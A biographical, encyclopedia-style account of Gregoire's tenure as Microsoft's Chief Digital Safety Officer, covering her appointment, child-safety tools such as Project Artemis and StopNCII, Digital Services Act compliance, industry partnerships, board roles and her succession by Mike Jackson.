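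Gregoire's first-person post of May 2017 is the best evidence of her own part. She had travelled to India in November 2016 with officials from the US Department of Justice and the FTC. They met police to press for action against fraudulent call centres, and talked to outsourcing companies about the damage to their industry's reputation. Indian police had already raided more than 12 call centres that autumn, and the raids on Microsoft's list of 16 came two years after her visit. In May 2017 she was also teaching people to recognise the scam at public events in Washington state with the FTC, the state attorney general and AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

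## Chief Digital Safety Officer: appointment, duties and succession

Gregoire became Microsoft's Chief Digital Safety Officer in 2019 or the first days of 2020 and held the post for about six years. She had previously worked in the Digital Crimes Unit, mainly against fraudsters outside the company and on tools for finding abuse images. Her new job covered illegal and harmful content on Microsoft's own services, such as Bing and Xbox.

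### Appointment

Microsoft does not appear to have announced the appointment. In late November 2018 Gregoire was still an assistant general counsel in the Digital Crimes Unit. On 9 January 2020 SiliconANGLE (2020) called her Microsoft's "digital safety chief", the earliest dated reference to her in the new role. Microsoft published a post of hers the same day, but the bylines on its website cannot be used to date her appointment.

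Her undated Internet Governance Forum biography narrows the possible dates of her appointment. It lists the new title, gives 2019 as the end of her work on crime, and credits her with "over 6 years" on the port commission in wording that implies she was still a member. She passed six years in March 2019 and left at the end of that year, so the biography probably dates from between those points. If so, she took the Microsoft post in 2019 and held both positions for some months. This depends on the exact wording of one biography, and her biographies have been wrong about dates before.

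### Jacqueline Beauchere's earlier post

Microsoft already had a Chief Online Safety Officer, Jacqueline Beauchere. She was the first person with that title, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Chief Online Safety Officer*, and was to start in March, probably of 2013. She was appointed in her thirteenth year at the company and left in 2021 after nearly 22 years there, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jacqueline Beauchere*.

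Gregoire and Beauchere held their similarly titled posts at Microsoft at the same time, so Gregoire was not simply Beauchere's replacement. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, hired Beauchere in September 2021 as its first global head of platform safety, Axios' *Snap hires first Global Head of Platform Safety* (2021) described her as Microsoft's current chief online safety officer. Gregoire had by then been in her own post for at least 20 months.

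Beauchere's title in those months is less certain. Microsoft lists her as "Global Digital Safety Advocate" beside a post from November 2019. She may have changed titles around the time Gregoire took charge of strategy, in which case Axios used the old one. Or Microsoft may have put a later title on an older post, as it did with Gregoire's. Either way, Beauchere still worked at Microsoft well after Gregoire's appointment.

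Their backgrounds and jobs also differed. Beauchere came from marketing and communications. She had led a programme at MSN, Microsoft's consumer internet service, that taught people about spam, phishing, identity theft and children's safety, and had then spent several years presenting the company's safety work to the public, governments and academics. Gregoire was a lawyer whose job was to set strategy.

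Gregoire seems to have taken over some of the public education work after Beauchere left. Each February from 2023 to 2026, Microsoft published a post under her name around Safer Internet Day, an annual awareness campaign. The 2023 and 2024 posts presented the company's research on families and online risk. The list of her posts includes none of this kind for 2020, 2021 or 2022, when Beauchere or others may have done this work.

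### What the job covered

Gregoire was responsible for a strategy for the whole company, which her biographies divide into technology, policy and partnerships. Microsoft's services need different safeguards. For example, strangers meet in Xbox chats, while Bing shows pictures hosted on other websites. A company-wide officer can set common rules and get product teams to share tools, but those teams still have to build the safeguards.

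Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described a similar division of labour in *GC Microsoft Reorganization Memo* (2021), sent to the legal and external affairs department. He wrote that the department's teams would work with regulators and coordinate across the company, while engineers and others would "assume direct responsibility for huge amounts of work". The announcements under Gregoire's name show what her job covered, but under such an arrangement she would have coordinated much of the work without carrying it out herself.

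#### Detecting grooming

The announcement of 9 January 2020 concerned Project Artemis, a tool for detecting grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. PhotoDNA could not do this, because every conversation is new. Artemis, as SiliconANGLE and Engadget's *Microsoft releases a free tool to fight online child abuse* (2020) described it, worked on written chats:

1. The software looked for patterns of communication that predators are known to use.
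2. It gave the conversation a rating for how likely it was to be grooming.
3. The company that ran the chat service used the rating to flag conversations for human moderators.
4. A moderator read each flagged conversation and decided whether to inform the police.

The rating was only an estimate, so each company had to choose the level at which a moderator would review a conversation. A lower threshold caught more abuse but also led moderators to read more innocent private conversations.

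The project began at a Microsoft hackathon in November 2018, when Gregoire was still in the Digital Crimes Unit. The charity Thorn helped build the tool, as did The Meet Group, Roblox and Kik, which all ran services with chat. Microsoft had been testing it on Xbox chats and was considering it for Skype. Other companies could have it for free, and Thorn took over the licensing on 10 January.

Microsoft has since removed the text of the announcement as out of date (Microsoft, 2020). It is unclear whether Microsoft still uses Artemis, or how many companies adopted it.

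#### Rules on intimate images

On 5 September 2024, Gregoire published an update on Microsoft's approach to intimate image abuse, the sharing of sexual pictures of people without their consent. Microsoft's rules already prohibited sharing such pictures, including realistic ones made with AI.

The update announced a partnership with StopNCII, a British-run service for adults who fear that someone will circulate their pictures. A user makes a digital signature of a picture on their own phone or computer. The picture stays there, and participating companies receive only the signature. Microsoft used the signatures to keep matching pictures out of Bing's image search results.

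Like PhotoDNA, the system misses any picture without a signature, and victims cannot submit pictures they do not know about. Removing a result from Bing leaves the picture on the website that hosts it.

#### Compliance and transparency reports

In his 2021 memo, Smith listed digital safety among the areas where he expected new regulation, and said Microsoft wanted to be ready before the laws took effect. Gregoire had already worked on this in Europe. On 21 December 2020, six days after the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, she and Casper Klynge, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, published a joint post on the company's commitment to digital safety.

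The act became law in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, and the Commission put Bing in that group in April 2023. These services must assess the risks they create for society, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine a company up to six per cent of its worldwide turnover for violations.

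The first group of services had until late August 2023 to comply. On 25 August, Microsoft published Gregoire's update on its compliance. The update is the company's own account, so the later audits are a better test of whether it complied with the law.

The act also requires companies to report regularly on the content they remove. Microsoft has its own Digital Safety Content Report, which covers its approach to child sexual exploitation and abuse. The company now sends readers of the withdrawn Artemis announcement to that report.

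#### Outside partnerships and generative AI

Abusers move between services, so companies have a reason to share tools and information. In June 2020 Microsoft and other members of the Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, announced a plan called Project Protect. Gregoire's Microsoft post about the plan listed five areas of work. One was developing technology that companies could use together, to which Microsoft had contributed PhotoDNA and its grooming detection technique. Another was joint action with governments and civil society. The coalition had recently produced public announcements to help parents and children stay safe online during the COVID-19 pandemic.

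By 2024 the partnerships also covered generative AI, which can produce new abuse images that don't appear on lists of known ones. On 23 April Gregoire announced that Microsoft had joined a set of child safety commitments organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on technology and society. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed, among others. The companies agreed to keep abuse material out of their training data, to test whether models could produce it before releasing them, and to keep checking for misuse afterwards. The commitments were voluntary, so no regulator could penalise a company for breaking them in the way the Commission can for breaches of the Digital Services Act.

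After that, more of her published work was about AI. Her Safer Internet Day post in February 2025 dealt with abusive AI-generated content, and Microsoft published another on young people and AI on 12 November 2025. She also represented the company at public events, including a panel on child safety at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November 2023.

### Rank and place in the company

Gregoire began the job as an assistant general counsel, the rank she had held in the Digital Crimes Unit. She still held it on 21 April 2021, according to Launch Consulting's *Navigating Digital Safety* (2021). Her biography for that year's Eradicate Hate Global Summit listed her as a general manager, a management rank rather than a legal one. If both texts were up to date, she was promoted between late April and the end of 2021.

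Microsoft reorganised its legal and external affairs department in the same period. On 29 June 2021 Smith told staff that the digital safety team would move into Privacy and Regulatory Affairs, the group led by Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer. The responsible AI and accessibility compliance teams moved there too, and Smith promised the enlarged group substantial new investment. Gregoire's promotion may have been part of these changes, but there is no direct evidence of that.

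Brill had served on the US Federal Trade Commission for six years. At Microsoft she directed work on privacy, digital safety, responsible AI and technical standards, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Julie Brill*. Her group later added "Safety" to its name. It is unclear whether Gregoire reported to Brill directly or through another manager.

Gregoire's next known rank was vice president, which appears in her undated GIFCT biography. She probably reached that rank after 2021.

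The organisation above Gregoire changed twice more before her tenure ended. GeekWire reported that in 2025 Microsoft merged Brill's group with its Office of Responsible AI and its Technology for Fundamental Rights Group to form the Trusted Technology Group, under Teresa Hutson. It also reported that Brill left that July to start a consultancy, with Microsoft as her first customer. In February 2026 Jenny Lay-Flurrie, previously the chief accessibility officer, took over the group. GeekWire listed digital safety among its responsibilities, along with privacy, accessibility and responsible AI.

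### Industry and child protection boards

Gregoire was board chair of GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to stop terrorists and violent extremists from using their services. Its members share signatures of terrorist images and videos so that when one company identifies an item, others can look for copies.

GIFCT's biography of her is good evidence that she held the chair, since the organisation would know its own officers. It describes the post as current but gives no start or end date. She probably became chair after the 2021 summit, because her biography for that event omits the post, which would have been highly relevant to its subject of preventing violence driven by hate.

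She also served on the board of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, and on that of the International Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a separate organisation that works with other countries on child protection.

Gregoire served on the International Center's board first. The Internet Governance Forum biography lists that seat as a past position, so she had probably left by 2019, and she had certainly left by the time of the 2021 summit biography. Only the GIFCT text mentions her seat on the National Center's board, which it lists as current. She probably joined that board after 2021, but the dates of her service on both boards are missing.

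### Succession by Mike Jackson

The latest post listed under Gregoire's name as Chief Digital Safety Officer was published on 9 February 2026, the month Lay-Flurrie took over the group. By that summer, Mike Jackson had the job. Jackson, a lawyer, had joined Microsoft in 2020 and had been an associate general counsel and its head of legal and AI governance.

Jackson seems to have filled the post temporarily at first. *Mike Jackson*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, calls him "Interim Chief Digital Safety Officer". GeekWire then reported his promotion without the word "interim". Its article is undated but probably appeared in late May or June 2026. It gives 1 July as another employee's upcoming last day, and GeekWire's regular column on job changes, *Tech Moves*, had no headline about Jackson between 25 February and 18 May.

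Jackson's interim title suggests that Gregoire left the role before Microsoft chose a permanent successor. She could have left at any time between her February post and Jackson's appointment, which is undated.

GeekWire described Jackson's new role as including children's safety, "tech responsibility" and international regulatory work, which overlaps with much of what Gregoire had done. As interim officer he also headed AI governance and AI legal work, and his team was responsible for safeguards in Microsoft's AI products for children and other vulnerable users. Gregoire had also worked on child safety in AI, but she is not known to have led the company's AI legal team. It is unclear whether Jackson kept both jobs after his promotion.

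The GeekWire report does not mention Gregoire. The public record does not show why she gave up the post, whether she left Microsoft or moved to another job there, or what she did next.
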